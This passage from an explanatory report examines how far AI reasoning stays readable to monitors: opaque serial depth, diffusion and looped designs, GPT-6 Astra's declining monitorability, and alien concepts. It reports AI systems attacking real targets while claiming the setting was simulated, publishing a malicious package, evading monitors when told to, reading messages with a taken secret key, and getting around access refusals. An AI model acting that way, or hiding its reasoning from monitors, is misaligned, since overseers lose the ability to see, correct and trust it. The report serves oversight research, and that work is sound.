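Unreadable memory could lengthen the chain further. An assistant might work for one company for a year. If it ends each day by writing notes in English, its hidden chain starts again the next morning, because people can read everything it carries over. But if it saves activations, each day's reasoning can build on the hidden results of the day before. By the end of the year, some items in its memory could be the product of 250 working days of reasoning that nobody could read. Sheffield and colleagues say that some models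 now keep memories as text, and they treat unreadable memories as a future possibility. They find them somewhat less worrying than COCONUT because the loop is much slower.

### Deciding which steps are readable

All these results depend on which steps count as readable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave that choice to whoever uses the measure. They suggest either testing whether people or other models can answer questions about the reasoning from the step alone, or considering what the step was trained to do. Text that a model learned to write by imitating people is probably readable, but activations trained only to help solve problems probably aren't.

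Sheffield and colleagues turn the second approach into a fixed rule that developers can apply before training a model. A step counts as readable only if it is "natural-language-rooted", which requires meeting three conditions. The model must first have learned to produce material that humans can understand at that step, which can include computer code and images. Its later outputs at that step must stay within the vocabulary it learned this way. And developers must not change the model so that it treats the tokens as a code for some other kind of data.

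COCONUT fails this test because activations can take many values that correspond to no token. Abstract chain of thought also fails, because it gives a model extra tokens to reason with but never ties them to words. Full-bandwidth transformers still write readable tokens, but they have a second path that bypasses those tokens, and the measure is based on the longest path. The third requirement also rules out having a model translate its activations into English-looking text and back at every step, since that text might be grammatical without meaning what it seemed to.

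The two teams disagree about methods that pass on a weighted blend of several tokens. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would count the blend as readable because it is made of ordinary tokens and the model's training hasn't changed. Sheffield and colleagues would not, because the model wasn't trained on such blends when it learned to predict text. The same model's opaque serial depth could therefore differ by a factor of hundreds, depending on which rule a developer used.

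However, the new rule is very lenient about text. It counts a chain of thought as readable even if the text turns into gibberish during training or leaves out the real reasons for an answer. Sheffield and colleagues chose this deliberately because they want a measure that developers can work out from a design alone and report publicly, and nobody can tell from a design how clearly the model will write.

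### A model that revises whole pages

DiffusionGemma, a Google model adapted from Gemma 4 26B A4B, shows how much this decision can matter. Most language models write from left to right, but DiffusionGemma starts with a canvas of 256 random tokens and revises them all together. It can make up to 48 revisions, although 12 to 16 are usually enough. When one canvas is finished, the model adds it to the prompt and starts another.

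Between revisions, the model passes on its current tokens along with a vector for each position. Each vector is a blend of the candidate tokens for that position, weighted by their probabilities. If "cat" has a probability of 60% and "dog" has 40%, the blend is 60% the vector for "cat" and 40% the vector for "dog". If people can't read these blended vectors, the hidden chain runs through all 48 revisions, and the upper bound on its depth is 608,016, which is 28.6 times the figure for the Gemma model that this model came from. If people can read them, the upper bound drops to 23,571, or 1.1 times the Gemma figure.

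Engels and colleagues tested this by removing information from the vectors. DiffusionGemma did as well as before on tests of programming, mathematics and science when they kept only the eight most probable tokens at each position, and also when they kept only the tokens with a probability of at least 3%. So on these tests, the model seemed to need only a short list of candidate words from the vectors.

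The words on the list also had to make sense. In replies to 800 prompts from real users, most of the tokens that passed the probability cutoff were guesses about the final text, meaning that they matched or resembled the word that ended up in that position, or matched one nearby. Many of the top eight tokens, by contrast, were meaningless, because late in the process the model often gives nearly all the probability to its first choice and the other seven are more or less arbitrary.

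This is good evidence that DiffusionGemma does little hidden reasoning between revisions, though benchmark scores would not reveal information the model used for purposes the benchmarks don't cover. Engels and colleagues do not extend their result to other models. DiffusionGemma's design pulls the vectors towards real words, and a different design, or a lot of training that rewarded only correct answers, could make them much harder to read.

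A person can read every intermediate state of a model and still be unable to follow its reasoning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a diffusion model whose canvas reads "The answer is 8" and, one revision later, "The answer is 7". A reader can see that the model changed its answer but not why. DiffusionGemma can change any token at any revision, and later words can affect earlier ones. Engels and colleagues found early signs that it sometimes reasons out of chronological order. Even so, monitors that read its output answered questions about its behaviour roughly as well as they did for Gemma 4.

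Sheffield and colleagues know about these results and still classify DiffusionGemma as a model with high opaque depth, because the blended vectors fail their rule. They doubt that this kind of analysis will work as well on larger models. A developer who followed their rule would have expected DiffusionGemma to be much less transparent than it turned out to be, but the experiment that showed this could only be done after the model was trained.

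### How deep the newest models are

Sheffield and colleagues give a rough formula for the depth of a standard transformer:

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

L is the number of layers, d is the number of activations per token, S is the length of the text in tokens, and the brackets mean rounding up. For Gemma 3 1B, the formula gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976, close to the 1,954 from the paper's detailed count. Only the number of layers affects the result much, because the formula uses the logarithms of the other two quantities.

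Developers have made their models larger mostly in ways other than adding layers. Across open models, depth has grown roughly as the fourth root of the number of parameters used per token, so a model sixteen times as large is about twice as deep. If training budgets keep growing fivefold each year, Sheffield and colleagues expect depth to grow about 22% a year, doubling every three to four years. None of the open models that reason in text has a depth above 17,000, and their developers have made long reasoning possible by having the models write more.

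Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro are both unusually deep for the number of layers they have. Kimi-K3 uses a relative of DeltaNet, which Sheffield and colleagues find somewhat concerning. They attribute DeepSeek-V4-Pro's high figure to a flaw in the measure. In each of its 61 layers, the model twice runs a procedure that repeatedly rescales a table of 16 numbers until its rows and columns balance. Each run adds about 100 to the depth, for a total of 12,200. But the procedure has no learned parameters, so it can't contain any hidden reasoning worth worrying about.

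Companies rarely publish the designs of closed models. In early September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, used a method called recurrent depth. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) explained that this could save computing power but would mean that some of the model's reasoning was not in natural language. According to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), OpenAI disputed reporting that a new technique might have made Astra's thoughts less transparent.

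Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded on X on 2 September. Semafor reported that he wanted to head off a race towards models that nobody can monitor. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, an online analysis, quotes his post. Pachocki wrote that the depth of the computation graph in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He also wrote that the monitoring of written reasoning was fragile and getting worse for reasons that did not depend on architecture.

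The method in the report resembles a looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times before it writes each token. A looped transformer is not obviously harder to monitor than an ordinary model of equal depth. A model that runs 32 layers twice has about the same depth as one that runs 64 layers once. Raschka, who writes about machine learning, argues that reusing layers adds hidden computation before each token, but so does making the model bigger, and neither stops the model from writing out its reasoning.

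But the number of loops may be much easier to change than the number of layers. Huginn, an experimental looped model, was trained with up to 32 loops and could then run with 64. Ryan Greenblatt, one of Sheffield's co-authors, observed that Pachocki's statement would still be true if Astra's number of loops were adjustable and OpenAI had set it low for now. More loops might not be worth the extra computation, though. According to an AI-written literature summary in the online analysis, the largest looped model in published research uses only two loops.

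How much a looped model can reason without writing also depends on how its loops share information. A transformer stores intermediate results at each token and uses them when processing later tokens. If the first loop can use results that the last loop stored at an earlier token, information can pass from the top of the network back to the bottom without becoming text. Sheffield and colleagues calculate that depth would then grow in proportion to the length of the text, as it does in the worst case for a recurrent network. There is no public evidence about whether Astra does this.

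OpenAI hasn't published either of the depths being compared in the phrase "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Sheffield and colleagues think that the models just before Astra may have been as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower. In that case, Astra could be two or three times as deep as its immediate predecessors, an increase that would take several years at the usual rate. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher quoted in the online analysis, doubts that limits on depth offer much reassurance. He has been asking experts on circuits about them, and their view so far is that a limit has to be very low before it rules out much.

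### What models can solve without writing

Researchers can also measure unwritten reasoning directly, by giving a model problems and not allowing it to write anything before its answer. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* did this with 37 sets of problems, 31 of which have single-token answers. The post reports the number of hidden reasoning tokens for roughly 71,000 of Astra's answers, and it was zero for all of them.

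Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, on 33 of the 37 sets, and its score was 19.5 percentage points higher on average. But its results were very uneven:

| Problems | GPT-5.5 | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Chains of lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Difficult science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 64% | 89% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
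| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |
| KenKen (number grids) | 3% | 15% |

People usually solve the last three kinds of puzzle by trying something, following the consequences and going back if it fails. A limit on successive steps should hurt performance most on such puzzles, so the low scores roughly fit the theory. But chess puzzles also require following consequences, and Astra did much better on those.

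The researchers tried to express all this as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, at which the model succeeds half the time. They estimated 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. For Astra they first got two and a half hours, but the uncertainty ranged from 13 minutes to longer than their problems could measure, because the model scored almost perfectly on ten sets. They then added ten imaginary problem sets that would take people between 2 and 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail them all. This lowered the estimate to 19 minutes, with a range of 8 minutes to an hour. Their own guess is 15 to 40 minutes.

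The top of that range depends mostly on the assumption of total failure. One reader objected that Astra might well solve half of the problems that take people two to four hours, and that the data supported only a horizon of more than about 8 minutes. The researchers agreed that they need longer problems. A single figure may also be the wrong way to describe Astra, because its horizon was 15 seconds on KenKen and more than two hours on one of the monitoring tasks.

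A horizon of 20 minutes also doesn't mean that Astra silently does the equivalent of 20 minutes of thinking. A person might spend that long on a science question because she has to work out something the model has memorized. For oversight, it would be more useful to know how well a model can plan without writing, which the general horizon indicates only roughly.

Other tests also suggest a large jump. In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Subramani found that Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous top model, at questions that require several facts in succession. Astra still failed some kinds of question. In a test described in *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth*, Astra's horizon was about four times GPT-5.6 Sol's and seven times GPT-4's.

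### Why ability can grow faster than depth

A sevenfold difference in horizon between Astra and GPT-4 looks surprising if Astra is at most twice as deep. *Recurrent KV cache sharing* concludes that the depth OpenAI reported is a poor guide to what a model can do without writing down its reasoning.

Depth limits how many steps a network can take in a row, but training determines how well it uses them. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki says that improved pretraining, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, has made OpenAI's models much smarter even when they write no reasoning at all. A model that knows more may need fewer steps. Claude 3.5 Haiku had learned to link "Dallas" to "Austin" directly as well as through Texas, and a model with many such direct links could answer harder questions at the same depth. Developers can also train a model to do several steps in one pass that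 it would otherwise write out. This removes those steps from the text, but Sheffield and colleagues confirm that it leaves their measure unchanged.

Parallel work can also make up for some missing depth. When the researchers who estimated Astra's horizon put the numbers from 1 to 500 after each question, its score on competition mathematics rose by about 12 percentage points. The numbers contained no reasoning and Astra didn't write them, but they gave it more token positions at which to compute in parallel. A network that combines lookups in pairs, as it might combine swaps, needs only four rounds for ten lookups. This could help explain Astra's perfect score on chains of up to ten lookups, though nobody has shown that Astra combines them this way.

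A model can also have depth that it doesn't use, such as the 12,200 rescaling steps in DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Extra loops may add little if the model hasn't learned to use them.

Depth may still be important. The online analysis of Astra's architecture cites an estimate, from earlier experiments on open models, that 1.3 times as many layers are enough to double the horizon. If that were right, twice as many layers would make the horizon about six times as long, and a modest increase in depth could account for much of the difference between GPT-5.5 and Astra. But according to the analysis, the experiments had several confounders, and running the same layers again may help less than adding new ones.

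Measuring ability raises problems that measuring depth does not. A model may not use its full ability when it has to answer immediately, so a low score can underestimate what it can do. Researchers can train it to answer this way, but as Sheffield and colleagues point out, heavy training might teach it new abilities. If Astra does have an adjustable number of loops, OpenAI could separate the effect of depth from that of training by testing the same model on the same problems with different numbers of loops.

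## When written reasoning stops showing how a model thinks

GPT-6 Astra can solve more problems than earlier models could without writing out its reasoning, but it still writes it out on harder tasks, and supervisors still read it. How much they can learn from it depends on whether it is legible and faithful. A chain of thought is legible if a reader can understand it, and faithful if it reflects what led to the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying the 1 was legible but not faithful, because it did not match how the model had added. Monitorability measures how well a reader of the reasoning can answer questions about what the model is doing and why, so it depends on both properties.

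### Why people can read it in the first place

Language models learn to write by predicting text that people wrote, so their written reasoning at first looks like a person's. Developers then train them on problems with checkable answers. The model writes a chain of thought and an answer, and if the answer is right, training makes that kind of reasoning more likely. Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, points out that this second stage typically includes no reward for staying readable. The model's language could therefore drift, as the speech of isolated populations does.

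A simplified version of the score that this training tries to raise shows how:

score = C − β × D − λ × N

C is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. D measures how far the model's writing has moved from the way it wrote before this stage, N is the number of tokens in the reasoning, and β and λ set the size of the two penalties. No term in the formula measures whether anybody can follow the reasoning.

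Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, minus a length penalty λ of 0.001 per token. Two chains of thought both reach the right answer, one in 400 tokens of clear prose and the other in 150 tokens of private shorthand. Before any penalty for unusual writing, the clear prose scores 0.6 and the shorthand 0.85. The clear prose scores higher overall only if that penalty takes over 0.25 more from the shorthand than from the prose. Developers have a good reason to penalize length, since longer chains cost more to produce and models tend to write longer ones as this training improves their scores.

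Two things limit the drift. The penalty on D keeps the model close to its earlier, more human way of writing, although meaning can change without the wording changing. The model also has to write final answers that people understand, and maintaining a second language just for reasoning would be inefficient. Some developers also reward readability directly. DeepSeek, for example, trained its models to use language consistently in their reasoning.

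Training on the final answer can also change the written reasoning, because the same parameters produce both. Schulz cites 2025 research in which penalising a model for mentioning cheating in its output could make its chain of thought mention cheating less, even though the chain of thought was not graded and the model kept cheating.

### Leaving the reasoning alone

OpenAI's main approach to this problem has been to avoid grading the reasoning. If a developer took points off whenever a model's reasoning mentioned breaking a rule, the model could avoid the penalty either by no longer breaking the rule or by no longer writing about it. Pachocki argues that a model rewarded only for results has no direct incentive to keep bad intentions out of its chain of thought. He accepts that this approach can't reveal tendencies that don't depend on written reasoning, but it lets supervisors monitor the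 extra ability that a model gains from reasoning in writing.

OpenAI designed its first public reasoning model, o1-preview, to hide its chain of thought from users. According to Pachocki, this was mainly to protect the text from pressure to supervise it, and also to stop others from training their own models on it. A company that shows customers a model's reasoning has a motive to make that reasoning polite.

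This policy does more for faithfulness than for legibility. A developer who never grades the reasoning also never rewards it for being clear, so it can become harder to read. Rewarding clarity would counter that, but Schulz warns that it might limit what the model can do and encourage it to hide unwelcome thoughts. Indirect grading is also hard to avoid. If a developer trains several versions of a model and releases the one whose reasoning looks least concerning, the developer selects for good behaviour, but also for bad behaviour that doesn't appear in the text.

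In September 2026, Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on this kind of monitoring was "progressively diminishing". He gave three reasons. The first is that reasoning is no longer a separate stage. An agent booking a trip might write itself a note, search for flights, message a hotel, then write another note. OpenAI has to supervise many such messages and tool calls, which blurs the boundary around the text it wants to leave unsupervised. The second is that models have become better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. The third is that better pretraining lets models do more without writing, so there is less text to monitor.

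Some of these problems look easier to fix than others. Developers could partly restore the boundary by having one model write the reasoning and another write the messages, so that training on the messages would not change the parameters that produce the reasoning. Schulz describes proposals of this kind, which would need more computing power. Giving up the improvement in pretraining would be much harder, because that improvement also makes the models more useful.

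Pachocki hopes that a better understanding of how different training objectives interact will help, and he wants to combine reading the text with monitors that can access the network's activations. He still expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress. His essay contains no measurements, but it carries some weight as an admission by the chief scientist of a company that had bet primarily on this method.

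### Garbled words and alien ideas

A chain of thought can become unreadable in its wording or in its ideas. When the wording is unreadable, the text looks like an unknown language, or like English with the wrong words in it. Evaluations of OpenAI's o3 in 2025 found that its reasoning used unusual terms in non-standard ways, forming a dialect that could be hard to interpret.

Schulz calls this linguistic drift. In a full case, a reader with today's knowledge of languages and abbreviations couldn't reconstruct what the text means, so common abbreviations and switches between languages don't count. Text still counts as drift if somebody could translate it after studying a large collection of the model's reasoning. Drift of this sort is therefore a serious inconvenience for supervisors, but they may be able to recover from it.

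Alien reasoning is much harder to recover from. Under Schulz's definition, the text uses normal language, with no unnecessary new notation and nothing hidden, but human experts can't follow its concepts or chain of reasoning. They are like a layperson reading a proof in a very abstract area of mathematics, who may know many of the words and still have no idea what is going on.

Suppose a model that designs bridges writes, "The load is quiet on the left, so the joint can be late." The bridge turns out well, but no engineer can explain the sentence. If "quiet" is the model's word for low vibration, and the engineers would understand once the model defined it, this is linguistic drift. The reasoning is alien if they still couldn't follow it after the clearest explanation the model could give. A reader can't tell which it is from the sentence alone.

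The definition requires that the ideas experts can't follow help the model perform better. If the model performs just as well with every such passage removed, the passages don't qualify. This excludes nonsense that a model has picked up by accident. Steps inside a single forward pass don't count either, because the model has to be using its written reasoning. A model also doesn't qualify if researchers trained it to reason this way for a demonstration.

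The test of usefulness is hard to run fairly because extra tokens can help a model even if they mean nothing, as the list of numbers helped Astra with competition mathematics. A model might do worse without its sentence about the quiet load only because the prompt is shorter. A fairer comparison would replace the sentence with the same number of meaningless tokens and check whether the bridge got worse.

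In October 2025, Schulz concluded that nobody had shown that existing models use any of these forms of reasoning to a significant degree unless researchers had trained or instructed them to. Alien reasoning would probably arise only in very capable models, once thinking in terms that people understand starts to hold them back. This is a conjecture, but there is a real conflict between oversight and ability, because training a model to reason only in ways its monitors can follow could also prevent it from finding better ways to reason.

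Models could also hide meaning in text that looks ordinary, but OpenAI's current evaluations indicate that Astra can't carry out its reasoning this way.

Pachocki uses "alien" in a different sense in the title of his essay. Pierucci and colleagues explain that he is referring to the unusual origin of machine intelligence and its uneven abilities. A mind can be alien in that sense and still write reasoning that any engineer could follow.

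### Plain words that did not decide the answer

In the remaining case, a model might settle on an answer for one reason and then write down another. This is the easiest case to miss because the text reads normally. Schulz, drawing on 2025 research, distinguishes reasoning that a model needs to reach its answer from reasoning it could do without, which may be an explanation added afterwards.

A long and badly flawed chain of thought in 2026 showed how much can depend on this. Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, was taking part in a cybersecurity exercise against a fictional company. It was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it access. Over many hours, it took harmful actions on the real internet while repeatedly writing that its surroundings were simulated. One of these actions was publishing a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed.

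In its first account, on 30 July, Anthropic largely accepted this, saying that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. *Claude also hacked external companies during cyber evals*, an online response, objected that researchers need a better way to think about a model's beliefs when its reasoning is motivated. After a longer investigation, Anthropic agreed that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said it believed.

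Separate copies of Mythos 5 provided part of the new evidence. They saw each result the model had received, without the rest of the record, and judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. In its original reasoning, the model clearly recognised such evidence only three times, about 1% of cases. It described the results as part of the simulation in 72% of cases and ignored the question of whether they were real in the other 27%.

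This comparison exaggerates the problem somewhat. Only the original model had an instruction that there was no internet access, which gave it a reason to doubt what it saw. Anthropic also asked the copies directly whether each result looked real, whereas the original model had to raise the question itself.

A second experiment avoids most of these difficulties. The researchers returned to the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package, added clearer signs that the network was real, and let the model continue many times. The share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. If believing that everything was simulated had allowed the model to go ahead, weakening that belief should have made it do so less often.

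The belief did have some effect. When the researchers added a line stating that the model had reached a live machine on the public internet, it never published the package by the original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so. Mythos 5 apparently needed to be certain that the machine was real before it would stop, although doubt was enough to change what it wrote.

The model's answers to questions also changed in ways that the evidence could not explain. The researchers paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to the plan, it acknowledged that they might in about 88% of its answers. By action 250 of 1,881, that had fallen to about 15%, even though the signs of a real network had grown stronger. The model was also about twice as likely to acknowledge possible harm when told that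 its answer was a private note (27%, compared with 13%).

When the model wrote that there was some chance of harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, it retracted this and wrote that everything was certainly simulated. It stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7%.

Anthropic did not find that Mythos 5 knew it was being misleading, though the company's tools for reading activations gave weak evidence that some of the model's statements were more confident than its internal state. Much of the behaviour may have a simpler explanation. Once the model was following a plan, its own recent activity seemed to outweigh what it had read earlier, and its reasoning may have changed to fit that activity. A reminder to stay within the limits of the task stopped the model immediately in 90% of runs when the reminder came last in the text, but in only 40% when three of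 the model's turns followed it.

In the same investigation, Claude Opus 4.7's written reasoning was more informative. The model wrote that its target was a real company, but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it attacked much less often. Its behaviour was reckless but depended on the assumption it had written down, so a reader would have known what to correct.

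Anthropic still trusts written reasoning and answers to questions more than its other methods, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. But it warns against treating a model's stated belief as proof of its actual one. A supervisor can check whether they match by changing the evidence and seeing whether the model's actions change along with its words.

### What OpenAI found in Astra

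Astra's design is disputed, but there are published tests of its written reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Its chain of thought is less likely to contain incriminating information, and it has more control over what it writes there. When OpenAI instructed it to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded. The overview notes that these findings rest largely on tests with such instructions. It also reports that Astra is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions.

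OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares three kinds of monitor by the share of misbehaviour each catches. The first gets the model's inputs and chain of thought. The second gets the inputs, the outputs and all of the model's tool use, but no chain of thought. The third gets both the chain of thought and the actions, and OpenAI uses this kind to monitor Astra in practice. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card as finding that the third kind also did significantly worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol for most output lengths. So monitoring Astra's actions as well doesn't fully make up for what is missing from its chain of thought.

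A model's control over its own reasoning is a problem because a chain of thought is more useful as evidence when the model isn't choosing its words for a reader. In Astra, this control increased during training, especially during reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards results. It had not grown in the same way in earlier models.

OpenAI is still investigating the cause. It is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the reasoning, and quite confident that changes to the architecture didn't cause it. Astra's greater control is correlated with its greater ability to act or answer without writing anything. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute, cited in the system card, suggest that the length of task Astra can do without written reasoning may have risen about tenfold. Both changes could come from a general improvement in the model, so the correlation doesn't show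 that one caused the other.

If OpenAI is right, its policy of leaving the reasoning alone has not been enough to keep the reasoning monitorable, and keeping the old architecture would not have been enough either. Architecture could still matter in future models. Several safety experts told Fortune they were less worried about Astra's own reasoning than about the precedent, because other companies might adopt looped designs and take them further until nobody could follow the reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

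### What a reader still catches

A chain of thought can be useful without being a complete account of a model's thinking. Schulz argues that supervisors could rely on it under two conditions: the model can't do anything catastrophic without written reasoning, and a monitor would notice if the model used written reasoning to do so. The argument would still hold if the model included irrelevant remarks or gave a false account of how it added two numbers. The research on necessary and unnecessary reasoning supports the second condition, since the models it tested in 2025 reported their steps faithfully when they needed the text to solve the problem.

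The first condition is less likely to hold for Astra, because the model can do longer tasks without writing out its reasoning. Developers can check the condition by repeating their tests of dangerous abilities without allowing written reasoning. Schulz recommends adding meaningless tokens so that the tests don't underestimate what the model can do.

Written reasoning still reveals things that a log of actions would not, such as when a model considers contacting another agent but doesn't do so. OpenAI read a sample of GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning on a set of very difficult security tasks and found that in 43% of the runs, the model speculated about whether other AI agents were present and might be contacted. The figure for Astra was under 4%.

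The text can also rule out an innocent explanation, such as that a model overlooked the limits of its task. When the UK AI Security Institute tested Astra in simulated security exercises, the model sometimes attacked targets outside its task. In a subset of runs chosen because they were more likely to produce such attacks, Astra considered the limits in its reasoning every time and often exceeded them anyway. It also frequently wrote that its surroundings might be simulated, as they were. The institute doesn't yet know whether that affected Astra's actions, and after Mythos 5 it would be unwise to assume that it did.

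OpenAI has also used monitors to look for misbehaviour in ordinary work. It had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol continue 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, with simulated tool responses. A monitor that relied partly on the models' reasoning flagged 34 serious cases for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case, a user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages without asking.

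A model that writes less incriminating reasoning could get fewer flags without behaving any better. Other evidence suggests that at least part of the improvement is real. In a separate test of how models respond to a warning or a refusal of access, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. A grader can observe these attempts from the models' actions.

Monitors that see only a model's actions remain useful for detecting the most destructive behaviour, which OpenAI says is often incriminating by itself. They are much less effective when a model causes harm by doing a job badly. If a model produces poor safety research, its actions may look the same whether it lacked the ability or held back on purpose. Losing written reasoning would matter most in cases like this.

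Anthropic tested new monitors on its own security incidents. These monitors read a model's reasoning after the fact, and they caught every incident except the one involving Mythos 5. In that case, the monitor accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated and concluded that no real harm had occurred. The same record contained signs of a real network, which a reader who already doubted the claim could have looked for. Anthropic's separate monitors for blocking actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour in these incidents.

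Whether this will last is in dispute. *Astra Is Hard To Monitor*, an online commentary, says that within a year this kind of monitoring will very likely be unable to do the job developers now give it. OpenAI is less definite, but says that similar declines in future generations would soon make it much less confident that it can detect many kinds of misbehaviour. It is studying whether it can reverse the growth in Astra's control over its own reasoning, as well as monitors that read activations instead of text.

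## Whether models use concepts that people lack

Schulz uses the term "alien reasoning" for written text that experts can't follow because it relies on ideas they don't have. The same thing could happen inside the network, where a pattern of activations might track something real and affect what the model does without matching any human concept. Some researchers expect this of advanced systems, while others expect people and machines to form much the same concepts because both learn from the same world.

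### Two ways to lack a concept

Someone from the thirteenth century who saw the plans for an air conditioner would not understand why cold air comes out of it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses this example in *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI. The design depends on laws of physics that nobody knew at the time. People were still able to learn the missing concepts, since they later worked out those laws and schools now teach them to teenagers.

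Some of a model's concepts might be impossible for people to learn, just as a dog can learn what "walk" means but not what a prime number is. If so, more time and better teaching wouldn't help. Supervisors could still measure when such a concept was active and what effects it had, but they could never say what it meant.

Pierucci and colleagues are interested in this second possibility and separate it from milder ones. For example, a mermaid is a new idea, but anyone who knows about women and fish can understand it. Some scientific hypotheses are so far from current research that scientists would be unlikely to think of them, but they could assess them once somebody wrote them down.

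One of their hypothetical examples is harder to classify. Suppose a feature in a model responds to a deceptive promise, a piece of music that seems about to end but doesn't, an exception that changes how a legal rule applies, and a late step in a program that changes its result. All of these overturn an expectation, but the model might be grouping them by something more precise. After seeing a few hundred examples, a person might learn to predict which cases belong to the group. If so, the concept would be one that people hadn't formed yet but could learn, even if it seemed ungraspable at first.

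### Why advanced models might use alien concepts

Yudkowsky writes that an AI doesn't build its thoughts from the concepts people use. He says that what lies behind GPT-3's billions of numbers would very likely not translate into human thinking, even if researchers could see it. He mostly asserts this, but he gives some of the reasoning in the previous item on his list. Words record only part of human thought, he argues, so a system that learns from words has to find its own way of producing them.

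A model can build an unfamiliar procedure entirely from familiar concepts, so evidence of strange procedures is only weak evidence of strange concepts. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, learned its own way of adding instead of carrying the 1, but it used concepts that schoolchildren have: the last digit and the approximate size of the sum.

*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay on a University of Chicago website, gives three reasons why AGI might learn concepts that people lack. There may be many reasonable ways to divide up the world, and the way people do it reflects their needs and the structure of their brains. Other concepts may also work better for a given task. And if the world is very different from how people picture it, a system's concepts will move further from human ones as the system becomes more accurate.

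The essay argues that these pressures apply unevenly. There may be no better way to recognise a dog than by the features people already use, so a stronger system would have no reason to stop using them. In physics, by contrast, people have replaced the basic concepts several times since the ancient Greeks, while their concept of a dog has hardly changed. People also invent concepts for particular activities, such as "pawn" for chess, and a system with activities of its own would presumably need its own concepts for them.

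However, a system with limited computing power has a reason to stay with simpler concepts, which may often be the human ones. Quantum mechanics, for example, describes a cannonball more accurately than classical mechanics, but the calculation would take an absurd amount of computation. According to the essay, this reason weakens as systems become more powerful, and a more advanced concept sometimes greatly reduces the computation needed to solve a problem.

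Pierucci and colleagues suggest that training AI agents to cooperate could also produce alien concepts. They cite experiments in which agents rewarded for solving a task together developed codes that worked almost perfectly but were hard for people to interpret. In other experiments, the code changed how the agents represented what they saw. Agents could therefore come to use a distinction because it helps them work together, even if it means nothing to people.

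The best-known prediction about when models will use concepts that people lack comes from Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher then at OpenAI. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) describes a graph he used to draw of how interpretability changes as models get stronger. Very simple models are easy to read; a linear regression, for instance, is just a list of weights. Somewhat larger models are harder to read because they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need and use confused approximations instead. As models approach human performance, their concepts become clearer. Beyond that level, Olah expected the concepts to stay clear but become increasingly alien.

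Some evidence supported the rising part of the curve. Olah had found that InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, was easier to interpret than AlexNet, an older and weaker one. The falling part was a guess about systems that did not exist. Hubinger thought the fall might depend on who was interpreting the model, and that a person with enough help from AI could perhaps keep following the concepts past the point where the curve turned down.

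The curve also represents ability as a single quantity, but models are better at some subjects than others. If Olah is right, a model should therefore start to become alien at different times in different subjects. This should already have happened in chess, where machines overtook the best human players decades ago.

### Why concepts might be shared

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, thinks that the world leads learners towards certain concepts. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) gives the example of a gear. A gear consists of a huge number of atoms, but anyone who wants to predict what the rest of the gearbox will do needs only one number, the gear's angle. Almost nothing else about the atoms makes a difference further away, so an alien engineer would probably use the angle too.

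Wentworth's hypothesis is that most physical systems have short summaries like this, which contain everything that matters at a distance. It also holds that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language, and that many different kinds of mind will learn roughly the same ones. Wentworth presented the hypothesis as something to test, and said that the tools for testing it did not exist yet. He hoped to build an "abstraction thermometer", which could be pointed at any system and would return its natural concepts in a standard form.

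Oversight depends heavily on whether people use the same concepts as AI systems. Every AI system could learn the same good, short summaries of the world while people used cruder versions or missed some entirely. In a comment on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, a reader also objected that a summary can be useful without being the only useful one. Scientists often disagree about the right concepts for the same phenomenon, so several good sets may exist.

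Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, later proved a result about when one mind's concepts can always be calculated from another's. Suppose Alice and Bob observe the same two things, X₁ and X₂, and make identical predictions about them. Each explains the observations by some hidden quantity, called a latent, and their latents may be completely different. Alice wants to be sure that her latent, Λ, can be calculated from Bob's, whatever his is.

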